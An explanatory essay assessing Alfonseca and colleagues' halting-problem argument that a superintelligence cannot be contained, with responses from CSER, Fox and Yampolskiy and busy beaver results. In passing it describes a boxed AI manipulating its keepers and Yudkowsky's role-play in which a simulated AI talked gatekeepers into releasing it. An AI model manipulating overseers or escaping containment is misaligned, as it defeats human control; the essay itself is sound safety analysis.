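# Responses to the Computability Argument Against Containing a Superintelligence

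## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a hypothetical machine that would outthink the best human minds in practically every field. His 2014 book on the subject dealt at length with the control problem, the problem of making sure that such a machine acted in people's interests. Containment means letting the machine run while preventing it from doing harm. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued that total containment is impossible in principle because there are limits on what any program can work out about other programs. These limits come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can settle.

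Bostrom divided the proposals for control into two classes. Under capability control, engineers limit what the machine can do by boxing it in physically, running it on inferior hardware, or installing tripwires that shut it down. Under motivation selection, they try to fix its goals in advance, for instance by programming in ethical principles. Alfonseca and colleagues review the known problems with these proposals. A machine sealed in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) is safe but close to useless, and a machine that can talk to its keepers may manipulate them. They then suppose that the box is perfect and that human experts can test the machine inside it before deciding whether to let it out. Even then, they think, a theorem from the 1930s rules out ever verifying that the machine is harmless.

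### The halting problem and the terms that go with it

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. The answer is obvious for some programs, such as one that prints one line and stops or one that only repeats itself, but no algorithm answers the question correctly for every program and every input. This follows from results published independently by Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937.

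The proof supposes that someone has written a program called Halts, which takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program stops on that input. A programmer could then use Halts to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and calls Halts to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halts reports that P stops, and stops if Halts reports that P runs forever. When Contrary is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts reports about it. This contradicts the supposition that Halts is always right, so no such program can exist.

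This leaves room for answers in many particular cases. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applied the halting problem to machine ethics some years before the containment paper, states that any algorithm that attempts the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer on infinitely many instances, but that an algorithm can still answer correctly on some. Running the program is one such partial method. If the program stops, the observer knows that it halts, but if it is still running after a year, the observer has learned only that it takes more than a year.

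A yes-or-no problem is undecidable when no algorithm finishes with the right answer on every instance. Mathematicians usually prove that a new problem is undecidable by reduction, which means showing that an algorithm for the new problem could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The standard setting for such proofs is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal machine can run any program given to it as input. Languages and systems with this power, including ordinary programming languages, are called Turing-complete.

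Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result in 1953. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it runs to more than a thousand lines, which can be checked by counting. It does apply to whether a program returns the square of every number it receives, so no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The proof uses the halting problem. Given any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I, discards the result, and then squares whatever number it received. The new program is a squaring program exactly when T stops on I. An algorithm that could identify every squaring program could therefore also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

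People still need to check programs for undecidable properties, so they use analyses that are limited in some way. A sound analysis classifies a program as safe only if it is safe, but it may miss some safe programs. A complete analysis classifies every safe program as safe, but it may also classify unsafe ones as safe. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a check that rejects every program is sound and one that approves every program is complete. When safety is undecidable, no algorithm can be both sound and complete for all programs and always finish.

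### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. In both, R is a program and D is the input it receives from the outside world.

The function Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it won't. The problem of computing it is what they call the harming problem. The function Control(R, D) calls Harm, disables the run if the answer is TRUE, and allows the run if the answer is FALSE. Control therefore permits R to run on D if, and only if, the run is harmless, and this is the containment problem. The "if and only if" sets a high standard. Control has to be sound, since nothing harmful may get through, and complete, since it may not stop anything harmless, and it has to reach its decision in finite time for every program and input that anyone could write down. (Their glossary has a looser definition, on which a machine is containable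 if some strategy stops it whenever there is "a reason to predict" harm. The proof concerns the strict version.)

The argument connects harm with halting through a small program, HaltHarm(T, I), which takes a Turing machine T and an input I. The program first runs T on I. If the run finishes, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people in a finite time. Running T on I can't itself hurt anyone, because a Turing machine only manipulates symbols on a tape. So HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans exactly when T halts on I.

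Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable, then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that some algorithm computes Harm(R, D) correctly, in finite time, for every program R and every input D.
2. Give that algorithm the program HaltHarm, with the pair (T, I) as its input.
3. The algorithm returns TRUE exactly when HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans, and so exactly when T halts on I.
4. Anyone who had the algorithm could therefore decide halting for every T and every I, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

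Suppose T checks the even numbers above two in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To determine whether HaltHarm would hurt anybody when run with this T, a perfect harm checker would have to settle the conjecture. It would also have to determine whether any other search that a programmer can write would succeed, since each search has a matching instance of HaltHarm.

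The proof works even if nobody runs HaltHarm, as long as someone could submit its text to the checker. The proof also doesn't depend on what harm is. If HarmHumans() is replaced with a routine that prints a greeting, the same four steps show that no algorithm decides which programs will print the greeting. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this point, describing the core of the argument as Rice's 1953 result with an unsafe function in place of some other behaviour. HaltHarm is also only two lines long and not intelligent in any sense.

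Alfonseca and colleagues reason that finding out whether R is harmful must not itself harm anyone, and conclude that Harm would have to simulate R running on D in isolation. This remark became important in the press, but the proof does not depend on it. A checker might reason about R's code without simulating it, and Theorem 1 rules out a perfect checker whatever its method.

### Where the assumption enters

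Theorem 1 is as secure as the undecidability of the halting problem. To apply it to superintelligence, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" adds Assumption 2, which has three parts. The program R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. The input D, which is the state of the world, must include every input that a universal machine can run. The language in which R is written must contain at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in finite time. The paper justifies the assumption by describing a superintelligence and the world it acts on as both "arbitrarily complex", which it takes to be in line with Bostrom's notion. It also cites Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. A superintelligence could presumably do at least as much. The paper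 concludes, as Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

The corollary can be read in two ways, and the assumption matters to only one of them. Read as a claim about all programs, it follows almost directly from Theorem 1. Anyone with a working Control could learn whether T halts by checking whether Control allowed or disabled HaltHarm(T, I). The paper also presents the corollary this way, as the claim that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

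The corollary needs Assumption 2, and arguably something more, if it is a claim about one particular superintelligence that has been built. HaltHarm is a single fixed program and only its input varies, so whether one machine does harm can be undecidable across the range of inputs it might receive. This is presumably why Alfonseca and colleagues want R to have universal power and D to be unrestricted. But the reduction works for a given machine only if, for every T and I, there is a situation in which the machine runs T on I and then does harm if and only if T has finished. The ability to simulate any program does not guarantee that such situations exist, and neither does a harmful operation in the programming language, which R might never call. Alfonseca and colleagues do not argue that these situations exist. They treat the superintelligent machine as a superset of the Turing machines and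 infer the corollary directly.

They also argue from Rice's theorem that people might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. They state the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, without the restriction to what the machine computes, and "displays superintelligence" would be one such property. To show how hard the checking would be in practice, they compare it with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops.

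### What the authors concede

The paper makes a weaker claim about practice than its title suggests. Immediately after the corollary, Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to verifying source code, another incomputable problem of practical importance. Researchers have made progress on such problems by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, Alfonseca and colleagues write, people deciding whether a machine is harmful would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

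This seems a large concession, since many people would call containment solved for practical purposes if engineers could push the error as low as they liked. But the paper supports it with general work on approximating the halting problem and does not construct an approximate version of Harm. An error rate also means little until somebody specifies the collection of programs over which to count the errors, and a superintelligence is unlikely to resemble a random draw from any collection that researchers have studied. A single error rate also lumps together approving a harmful program and rejecting a harmless one, which would have very different consequences.

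They also grant that people run ordinary software without guarantees that it is safe. Billions of programs run on connected machines, and nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends with the transmission of missile launch codes. People use their phones anyway, and nothing of the kind has happened. Everyone is confident, for all practical purposes, that their phone isn't one of the troublesome cases, even though the general problem of predicting what programs will do is unsolvable.

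"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" says it is "not obvious" that the same "practical safety" extends to a superintelligence, and that assumptions about later behaviour are harder to justify for programs that adapt through machine learning. It also says that computability theory cannot settle the question. It claims that the theory shows mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee a catastrophic risk of exactly zero from another. The theorem therefore rules out certainty about the safety of phones as much as of superintelligences. Any reason to worry more about a superintelligence has to come from somewhere else, such as how capable it is or how far it might change after testing.

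Manuel Alfonseca, the lead author, told the technology site Synced by email that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all" (*Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?*, 2021). He thought the same would be true of a machine only as intelligent as a person, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. He added that the theorem will remain a theoretical exercise if such machines never arrive.

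### The preprint, the journal version and the press

Some of this caution was missing from the preprint that the same six researchers posted five years earlier, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which has the same three algorithms, theorem, assumption and corollary. The abstract's claim that "such containment" is impossible in principle became a claim about "total containment" in 2021, and the heading of the central section changed from "Containment is incomputable" to "Total Containment Is Incomputable". The 2021 version also added the paragraph on approximate solutions and error rates, and a glossary entry on the halting problem, with a warning that some programs can be predicted to halt and that the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. The discussion of smartphones and practical safety was already in the preprint.

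Nearly all of these changes narrow the claim, but one small edit strengthens it. The 2016 abstract called the simulations needed for strict containment theoretically and practically "infeasible", and the 2021 abstract calls them "impossible". The title kept the unqualified phrase "cannot be contained".

On 11 January 2021, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where Cebrian and a co-author, Iyad Rahwan, worked, issued a press statement, *Computer Scientists* (2021). In line with the paper's title, it announced that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. The institute's parent body, the Max Planck Society, ran the same text under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. After the opening, the text says more exactly that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. It does not mention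 approximate solutions, or the phones that people use every day without proof of safety.

The statement also included an explanation by Rahwan that several outlets repeated. He said that a containment algorithm could inadvertently halt its own operations, and that nobody would then know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. This is partly right, since people waiting for a checker to answer can't tell a slow analysis from an endless one. But no algorithm in the proof halts itself by accident. The contradiction comes from assuming that Harm always finishes with the right answer. A reader who had only Rahwan's version might reasonably think that a better-engineered checker would avoid the problem.

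News coverage moved further from the mathematics. TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) stayed close to the press statement and quoted the paper's abstract. Synced put the answer "No" in its headline, though the article quoted Alfonseca's answer, "some cases, but not all". ScienceAlert, in an article first published that January and later republished, wrote that humans could "Almost definitely not" control a superintelligence. Its main reason was that people can't simulate a mind they can't comprehend. The authors do write that a superintelligence might have incomprehensible objectives, but comprehension has no role in Theorem 1, and the checker fails even on HaltHarm, which is perfectly comprehensible.

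Motherboard, Vice's technology site, had already raised a better objection in its coverage of the preprint. It suggested that even if one algorithm can't predict the behaviour of another, people might still be able to make an algorithm behave properly from the start. Alfonseca replied that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would stay harmless, if people could build one at all. His claim goes further than the theorem, which shows that no single procedure can sort all machines into safe and unsafe, not that nobody could build a safe one.

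Researchers who are also pessimistic about containment noticed the same gap. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, discussed the argument before the journal version came out and judged that the proof succeeds, "but only for arbitrary programs". CSER published its response on 25 February 2021, largely because of the press coverage. Its researchers wrote that many popular summaries presented the paper as proof that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. They reasoned that if this were true, there would be grounds to move resources away from AI safety and from formal verification, the established field of proving mathematically that a program meets a specification.

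### The premises in dispute

Hardly anyone contests the reduction from halting to harm. The responses are aimed at what has to be true for it to matter to a real machine:

- A safety check has to work for every program that anyone could write, and a proof about the one program that engineers have actually built would not be enough.
- A superintelligence has to be able to run arbitrary programs as subroutines, whatever the task in front of it.
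- The machine and its inputs are close enough to Turing's idealisation, with its endless tape and unlimited time, for theorems about that idealisation to apply.
- The check has to answer yes or no in every case and may never answer "unknown".
- Containment has failed if it ever stops a harmless run.
- Whoever contains the machine has to predict the harm before the run begins, because Control allows or disables the run as a whole.
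- A machine restricted enough for formal verification could not do the work that people want from a superintelligence, such as help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.
- "Harmful to humans" is a definite property of a run, exact enough to stand as a condition in an algorithm.
- The lack of an absolute guarantee is a special problem for superintelligence, even though nearly all software lacks one.

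## Which properties and which programs the theorem covers

The argument that people might not recognise a superintelligence rests on Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues state without its restriction to properties of what a machine computes. Without that restriction, the theorem is false. A Turing machine's rules refer to a finite number of conditions, called states. Having fewer than ten states is a non-trivial property, but anyone can decide whether a machine has it by counting the states in its table of rules. The correctly stated theorem doesn't cover this property, because a programmer can add useless states to a machine without changing its outputs.

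The error does not affect the four textbook problems the paper lists next. For example, whether a machine accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, depends only on the function it computes, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. It is less clear whether the theorem covers "harm humans" and "display superintelligence", the paper's examples of non-trivial properties. Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that acts on the world as a function of its program's output, and on that definition harm does depend only on what the program computes. But a real computer also affects the world by how it computes, since it draws power and takes time. A program that calculates the right drug dose in a second computes the same function as one that takes a year, but only the fast one is useful to the patient.

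### Fox's objection and the proof it leaves standing

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever it includes a machine, it includes every machine that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. Fox uses Rice's theorem to show that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, but the theorem doesn't settle whether a syntactic trait is decidable. Some are, such as having a given number of states, and others are not.

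He then argues that the traits people care about in an AI are probably syntactic. He conjectures that intelligence requires some limit on running time, and suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to give each of the same answers. Any non-trivial trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, because a programmer can add pointless loops to a fast program until it exceeds the limit, without changing its outputs.

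Fox treats containment similarly. He calls a machine contained if neither its outputs nor the way it computes them ever leaks dangerous information. The second condition makes containment a syntactic property. If a contained machine is altered so that it first writes a dangerous string on its tape, erases it, and then carries on as before, it still computes the same function, but anyone watching the tape could have read the string. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot show that containment, so defined, is undecidable, and that the question is open. He doesn't claim that it is decidable, and he accepts that containment is undecidable under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which concerns only outputs.

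This is a good objection to what Alfonseca and colleagues write about recognising superintelligence, where Rice's theorem is their only argument. It is much weaker against their main result, Theorem 1, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. Theorem 1 reduces the halting problem directly to the problem of deciding whether a program will harm people. It does this with a program called HaltHarm, which runs a Turing machine T on an input I and harms people if that run finishes. Fox mentions this reduction only in passing.

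The same construction seems to work for Fox's stricter definition. Given any T and I, a programmer can write a machine that simulates T on I and, if the simulation finishes, writes a dangerous string on its tape. As long as the simulation itself leaks nothing, the machine is contained exactly when T runs forever on I, so an algorithm that recognised contained machines would solve the halting problem. Fox could reply that any simulation might leak something to an observer who knew how to decode it. But if every simulation counts as a leak, the definition excludes most machines that anyone would want to contain and is little use as a safety standard.

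More generally, a trait can depend on how a machine works and still be undecidable. Turing's original paper proved, for example, that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. Fox offers his own example, the set of machines with n states that halt on every input, but his proof has a gap. He assumes that the set is decidable for each n separately, then uses a single algorithm that works for all n. If the machines use a fixed alphabet, there are only finitely many with n states, so for each n a finite list of the right answers exists, and a program could look them up. No single program can produce the list for every n.

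Fox does expect containment to turn out undecidable, but for a reason that has little to do with computability. He cites role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded three of five gatekeepers to let him out. These experiments are evidence that people are poor guards, a problem that would be just as serious for containment if every question about programs were decidable.

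### Machines with finite memory

Another way to avoid the theorem is to consider only real computers, which lack the endless tape of Turing's machine. A computer that can store n bits in total can be in at most 2^n different states, where a state is the complete configuration of its memory. Suppose it runs without outside input and each state determines the next. If it has not stopped after 2^n steps, it must have been in some state twice, and it will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore decide whether a program halts by running it for 2^n steps and seeing whether it stops.

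Harm is decidable in the same way, provided the checker can recognise a harmful state. If input keeps arriving, the checker has to follow every possible input from every state, but there are only finitely many combinations, so the search ends. The strict impossibility therefore does not hold for any real machine with a known limit on its memory.

The search could take impractically long even for a machine with one kilobyte of memory. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. Computer scientists know of no method that works for every such machine without an enormous search, although they haven't proved that none exists. A superintelligence with an internet connection could also store data elsewhere, so n would have to include the memory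 of every device it could reach.

Part of Turing's argument also applies to finite machines. Suppose a checker correctly decides halting for every program that fits in n bits, and the checker itself needs somewhat less than n bits of memory. Then the program Contrary, which runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, also fits in n bits, and the checker gets it wrong. A perfect checker for all programs up to some size therefore needs at least about as much memory as the largest of them. It needn't be intelligent, though, because it only has to search.

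The search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture shows how little may change in practice. On a real computer the search eventually runs out of memory, so whether HaltHarm hurts anyone depends only on whether there is a counterexample small enough to fit. This question is finite and much narrower than the conjecture, but even a kilobyte can hold numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody could check all of those one by one.

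The finite-memory objection is correct that checking is possible in principle, but there are far too many states to check by brute force. People rarely check programs this way, though. An engineer can reason about the code of a thermostat's controller to show that it never turns the heating on above 25 degrees, without visiting 10^2466 states, because the code was written to do one simple thing. Whether such reasoning is possible depends on the particular program, which is the subject of CSER's response.

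### Particular programs and arbitrary programs

CSER argues that Alfonseca and colleagues' reasoning fails because it relies on a result about arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides a property for every possible program, but people who deploy software want to know about the particular program they are deploying. CSER's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behaviour is easy to predict. The response compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

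The halting problem shows that every checker fails on some program, but that program may differ from one checker to another. No single program with a fixed input makes every checker fail. Suppose one checker always answers TRUE and another always answers FALSE. For any single program and input, one of them is right. Undecidability only makes sense for an infinite collection of cases, so a single machine in a single situation cannot be undecidable. The sensible question about such a machine is whether anyone can find a proof that it is safe.

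Standard mathematics cannot always prove that a harmless program is harmless, even when the program and its input are fixed. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. A version of HaltHarm that ran this machine would presumably be harmless, but nobody could prove that from the ZF axioms either.

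The comparison with Pythagoras shows that the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, which is all CSER needs to reject the claim that AI safety is mathematically impossible. But it gives no reason to expect that a proof exists for any particular AI. Goldbach's conjecture is also a particular statement, and no one has proved or disproved it. CSER concedes something close to this at the end of the response, where it says that AI programs may be too complex to predict in practice and that their unintended consequences are a great potential source of risk.

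CSER also suggests that an argument like Alfonseca and colleagues' proves too much, because it could show that all programs are unpredictable. By the same reasoning, nobody could trust a pocket calculator, since no algorithm can recognise every program that squares numbers correctly. But people can prove that simple squaring programs are correct, so the lack of a general test doesn't rule out a guarantee for a particular program.

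Alfonseca and colleagues accept a version of this conclusion for phones, whose absolute safety they think nobody can prove. But they can't accept it for the program that prints one line, so they need some difference between that program and a superintelligence. Assumption 2 provides this difference by letting the superintelligence simulate any Turing machine and receive an unrestricted range of inputs. This assumption weakens the charge, because the argument's conclusion is true for some ordinary programs that also have these abilities. A web browser, for example, can run any program that a web page contains, and it is impossible to write a perfect test for which pages will eventually make a browser do some specified thing.

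Roman Yampolskiy thinks that advanced AI is uncontrollable, but he accepts that people can fully control some programs. His example in *On Controllability of AI* is a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. Engineers can verify it from its source code, he writes, and it is fully controllable, explainable and safe. He concentrates instead on what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that handled it should also handle the easier cases. His pessimism is therefore a claim about one kind of system, and it needs support from something other than a theorem about all programs.

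### Why fixing the program may not be enough

CSER's distinction leaves out the program's input. HaltHarm is a single, very short program, but no algorithm can decide for every input whether it does harm. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every input whether a given universal machine halts, even if its code is fully known. So engineers would not escape the theorem just by examining one superintelligence rather than all possible programs.

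How much this reply achieves depends on what the engineers need to know. They can easily show that HaltHarm could hurt someone, because it does so when given any T that halts immediately. A developer who refuses to run programs that are harmful on some input can therefore reject HaltHarm without solving the halting problem. If a program is harmless on every input, a single proof might cover all inputs, just as the proof of Pythagoras' theorem covers infinitely many triangles. The undecidable question arises only when a program is harmful on some inputs and harmless on others, and the developer wants to allow every harmless run.

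A superintelligence could well be a program of that kind. A machine that knew enough to stop an epidemic would presumably know enough to start one, and there might be some instruction or situation that would lead it to do so. In that case developers couldn't reject the machine for being harmful on some input without giving up what they wanted it for, and they would have to distinguish among its inputs. But this is an argument from the machine's capabilities. The theorem applies only if the machine's harmful behaviour also depends on whether arbitrary programs halt, and Alfonseca and colleagues give no reason to think that it does. CSER makes a related point about people, who can also carry out any program with pencil and paper. Their actions are hard to anticipate, but they choose which procedures to follow for reasons, and this hardly makes them unpredictable in principle. (CSER goes on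 to propose building an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines at all.)

Yampolskiy's self-improving system is another case of a fixed program with varying input. Although the system keeps rewriting itself, the original program and its outside input formally determine every later version, so a proof of safety could still be about the original. The proof would have to cover every version the original could turn into, which is a far stronger result than a proof about the initial code alone.

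Developers also have to arrive at a particular program. A research programme might produce thousands of candidate systems, most of them unlike anything its designers had in mind, and the developers would want a test that picked out the safe ones. They couldn't specify in advance which systems the test would face, so their problem looks a lot like the general one that, according to the theorem, no algorithm can solve.

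The resemblance is incomplete because a research programme can produce only some of all possible programs, and restricting the collection can change the answer. For example, programs without loops or other forms of repetition always stop, so halting is trivially decidable for them. But a problem can also remain undecidable for a restricted collection. Suppose a programmer writes a separate copy of HaltHarm for each T and I, with T and I built into the code. These copies are a tiny part of all possible programs, but an algorithm that sorted the harmful ones from the harmless ones would still solve the halting problem. Whether a test could work for every system a research programme might produce depends on what those systems have in common, and Alfonseca and colleagues don't examine any research programme in enough detail to say.

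A laboratory only ever builds finitely many systems. A right answer exists for each one, and no theorem rules out finding these answers one at a time. But there may be no common method, so the amount of work can't be known in advance. People have rarely tried to settle an undecidable question for every member of a large finite collection, but they have tried with the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues chose as their illustration.

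### The busy beaver problem as a test

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game in 1962 to give simple examples of functions that no algorithm computes. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state, two-symbol machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. No algorithm can therefore compute S(n) for every n.

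When Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment with the busy beaver problem, mathematicians had solved it only for machines with fewer than five states. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had found one that runs longer before stopping. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that if five-state machines are too hard to analyze, inspecting a superintelligence for harm must be harder still.

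They also think that a superintelligence would be harder to check "from a computability point of view", which is doubtful. Someone who could solve the halting problem could find out whether a program R harms anyone when run on input D. They would write a program that simulates the run and stops only when harm occurs, then check whether that program halts. So, as long as a simulation can recognise harm, the harming problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem, and so is the busy beaver problem. A superintelligence would be harder to check because it would be much larger and more complicated.

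The five-state case is now settled. In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online project, bbchallenge.org, to solve it, and hundreds of people took part, most of them without academic positions. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof that S(5) = 47,176,870, a result the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove. The proof is written for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

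Blanchard and colleagues describe how the proof works. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most differ from others only in rules that they never use or in the names of their states. Removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789. The proof runs each of these through a series of programs that the project calls deciders. A decider always finishes, and it returns one of three results, which are that the machine halts, that it doesn't halt, or that the decider couldn't determine which. In the third case, the machine goes on to another method. The counts below are in roughly the order that the proof applies the methods, with two closely related methods combined.

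| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for a halt or a repeating loop | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short patterns on the tape | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets built from repeated words on the tape | 6,577 |
| Closed sets described by finite automata, including weighted ones | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| A separate proof for each machine | 13 |
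| Converting the machine into one already settled | 24 |

Nearly 97 per cent of the machines either halted quickly or fell into a loop that a program could recognise. Proving that most of the rest never halt required a closed set of configurations, where a configuration is the machine's state, its position on the tape and everything written there. The set includes the starting configuration and contains none in which the machine halts, and every step from a configuration in the set leads to another in the set. A machine that starts in such a set can never halt. The method works because the set can be much larger than the collection of configurations the machine actually visits, so nobody has to predict exactly what the machine will do.

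The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop, which is too long for simulation to reveal the loop. The Coq proof for Skelet #17 alone is almost 7,000 lines long. The names come from Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet. His 2003 list of 43 unsolved machines is the source of the "about 40" that Alfonseca and colleagues cite. All of those machines have now been shown to run forever.

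This result fits CSER's side of the argument well. The general problem is still undecidable, but people settled every case in a collection of more than 181 million, including the ones that Alfonseca and colleagues had given as examples of difficulty. The result is also consistent with the 2021 paper, in which Alfonseca and colleagues grant that the problem may be solvable for any given n. They write that Radó's proof implies the algorithm has to grow more complex without limit as n increases. (Their 2016 preprint had no such remark.) The computer proofs show some of this growth. Three of the methods were enough for all the four-state machines, with no individual proofs, while the five-state machines required several new methods and 13 individual proofs.

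The project has so far been unable to settle the six-state case, which has about 33 billion machines to consider. Blanchard and colleagues report that contributors had already written about 2,000 individual proofs. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* (2026) page listed 1,314 unsolved machines in January 2026, counting equivalent machines once, and the wiki's count has since fallen to 608. Some of these may halt after a time that no simulation could reach. The current record holder runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before halting, a number too large to write out in ordinary notation.

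Others are hard for a different reason. A machine called Antihydra, which contributors singled out in June 2024, in effect computes a sequence of numbers starting from 8. To get the next number, it multiplies an even number by 3/2, or multiplies an odd number by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens. Finding S(6) requires answering this question, which resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a similar rule.

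Hardly anyone expects Antihydra to halt. If the odd and even numbers come up as irregularly as they seem to, the chance that it ever will is less than 10^−224,000,000. If that assumption is right, this is as good as a proof for most practical purposes. But Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a probability of 1 that a machine will halt when someone has already proved that it won't. The small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues think containment could achieve is likewise only as reliable as the model behind it.

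Even a complete answer for six states would cover only blank tapes, because the busy beaver game starts every machine on one. The 2024 proof therefore doesn't establish what five-state machines do when the tape has something written on it. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, its behavior on a blank tape is already known, but no algorithm can decide on which other tapes it halts. It would be in the same situation as HaltHarm, even though its rules fit on a few lines.

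The busy beaver project has to determine whether Antihydra halts, because Antihydra is one of the six-state machines and S(6) depends on all of them. A developer whose system's safety depended on a similar question could decline to run that system and build a different one.

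## The objection that programs rarely behave as intended

Developers rarely prove that a program is safe before releasing it, and many word processors, web browsers and phone apps crash, lose data or let intruders in. Both sides of the dispute about containment make this observation. It can show that the impossibility theorem gives no special reason to worry about a superintelligence, because the theorem applies just as much to a word processor. It can also count against CSER's reassuring reply, which relies partly on engineers' ability to predict what their programs will do.

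### The word processor and the record of bugs

The word-processor argument, which is directed against the claim that containment is impossible, goes like this:

1. No algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will harm people, and word processors are among those programs.
2. People run word processors without any guarantee of safety, and it is reasonable for them to do so.
3. So the lack of a universal safety check is not in itself a reason to avoid running a program.
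4. So it is not in itself a reason to avoid running a superintelligence.

Assumption 2 does not distinguish a superintelligence from ordinary software here, because web browsers can run arbitrary programs, and so can many word processors, through macros (small programs inside a document). Alfonseca and colleagues accept the second premise in their remarks about phones. CSER nearly makes the whole argument when it suggests that similar reasoning would make all programs unpredictable, but its example is a program that prints one line, not unverified commercial software.

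The argument's conclusion is modest. To show that a superintelligence would be as safe as a word processor, someone would also have to show that its failures would be about as rare and as mild, and the argument supports neither claim.

The bug-record argument is directed against CSER:

1. CSER reassures its readers that engineers routinely predict some of the consequences of running a particular piece of code.
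2. Programs keep doing things that their engineers did not predict, including things that let attackers take over computers.
3. A superintelligence would be harder to understand than the programs that engineers already get wrong.
4. So engineers' success with ordinary programs is weak evidence that they could predict a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy (2021) supplies the material for this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism*, although he is responding to general skepticism about AI risk, not to CSER. He thinks the "abysmal safety and security of modern software" is a good guide to what to expect from future intelligent systems. Even for paid software, users typically have to agree to terms in which the developer disclaims all responsibility and gives no guarantee that the product works.

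CSER claimed only that engineers predict "some consequences", and it conceded that complex programs can have unintended ones, so a list of bugs does not refute it. Its argument is weaker where it says that a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort to write, and that engineers almost never need to ask whether their programs will halt. These claims are plausible for programs that people write for a purpose, but less reassuring for programs found by search. Antihydra, for example, was found in a search through six-state machines. Nobody designed it to be difficult, but mathematicians can't prove whether it halts.

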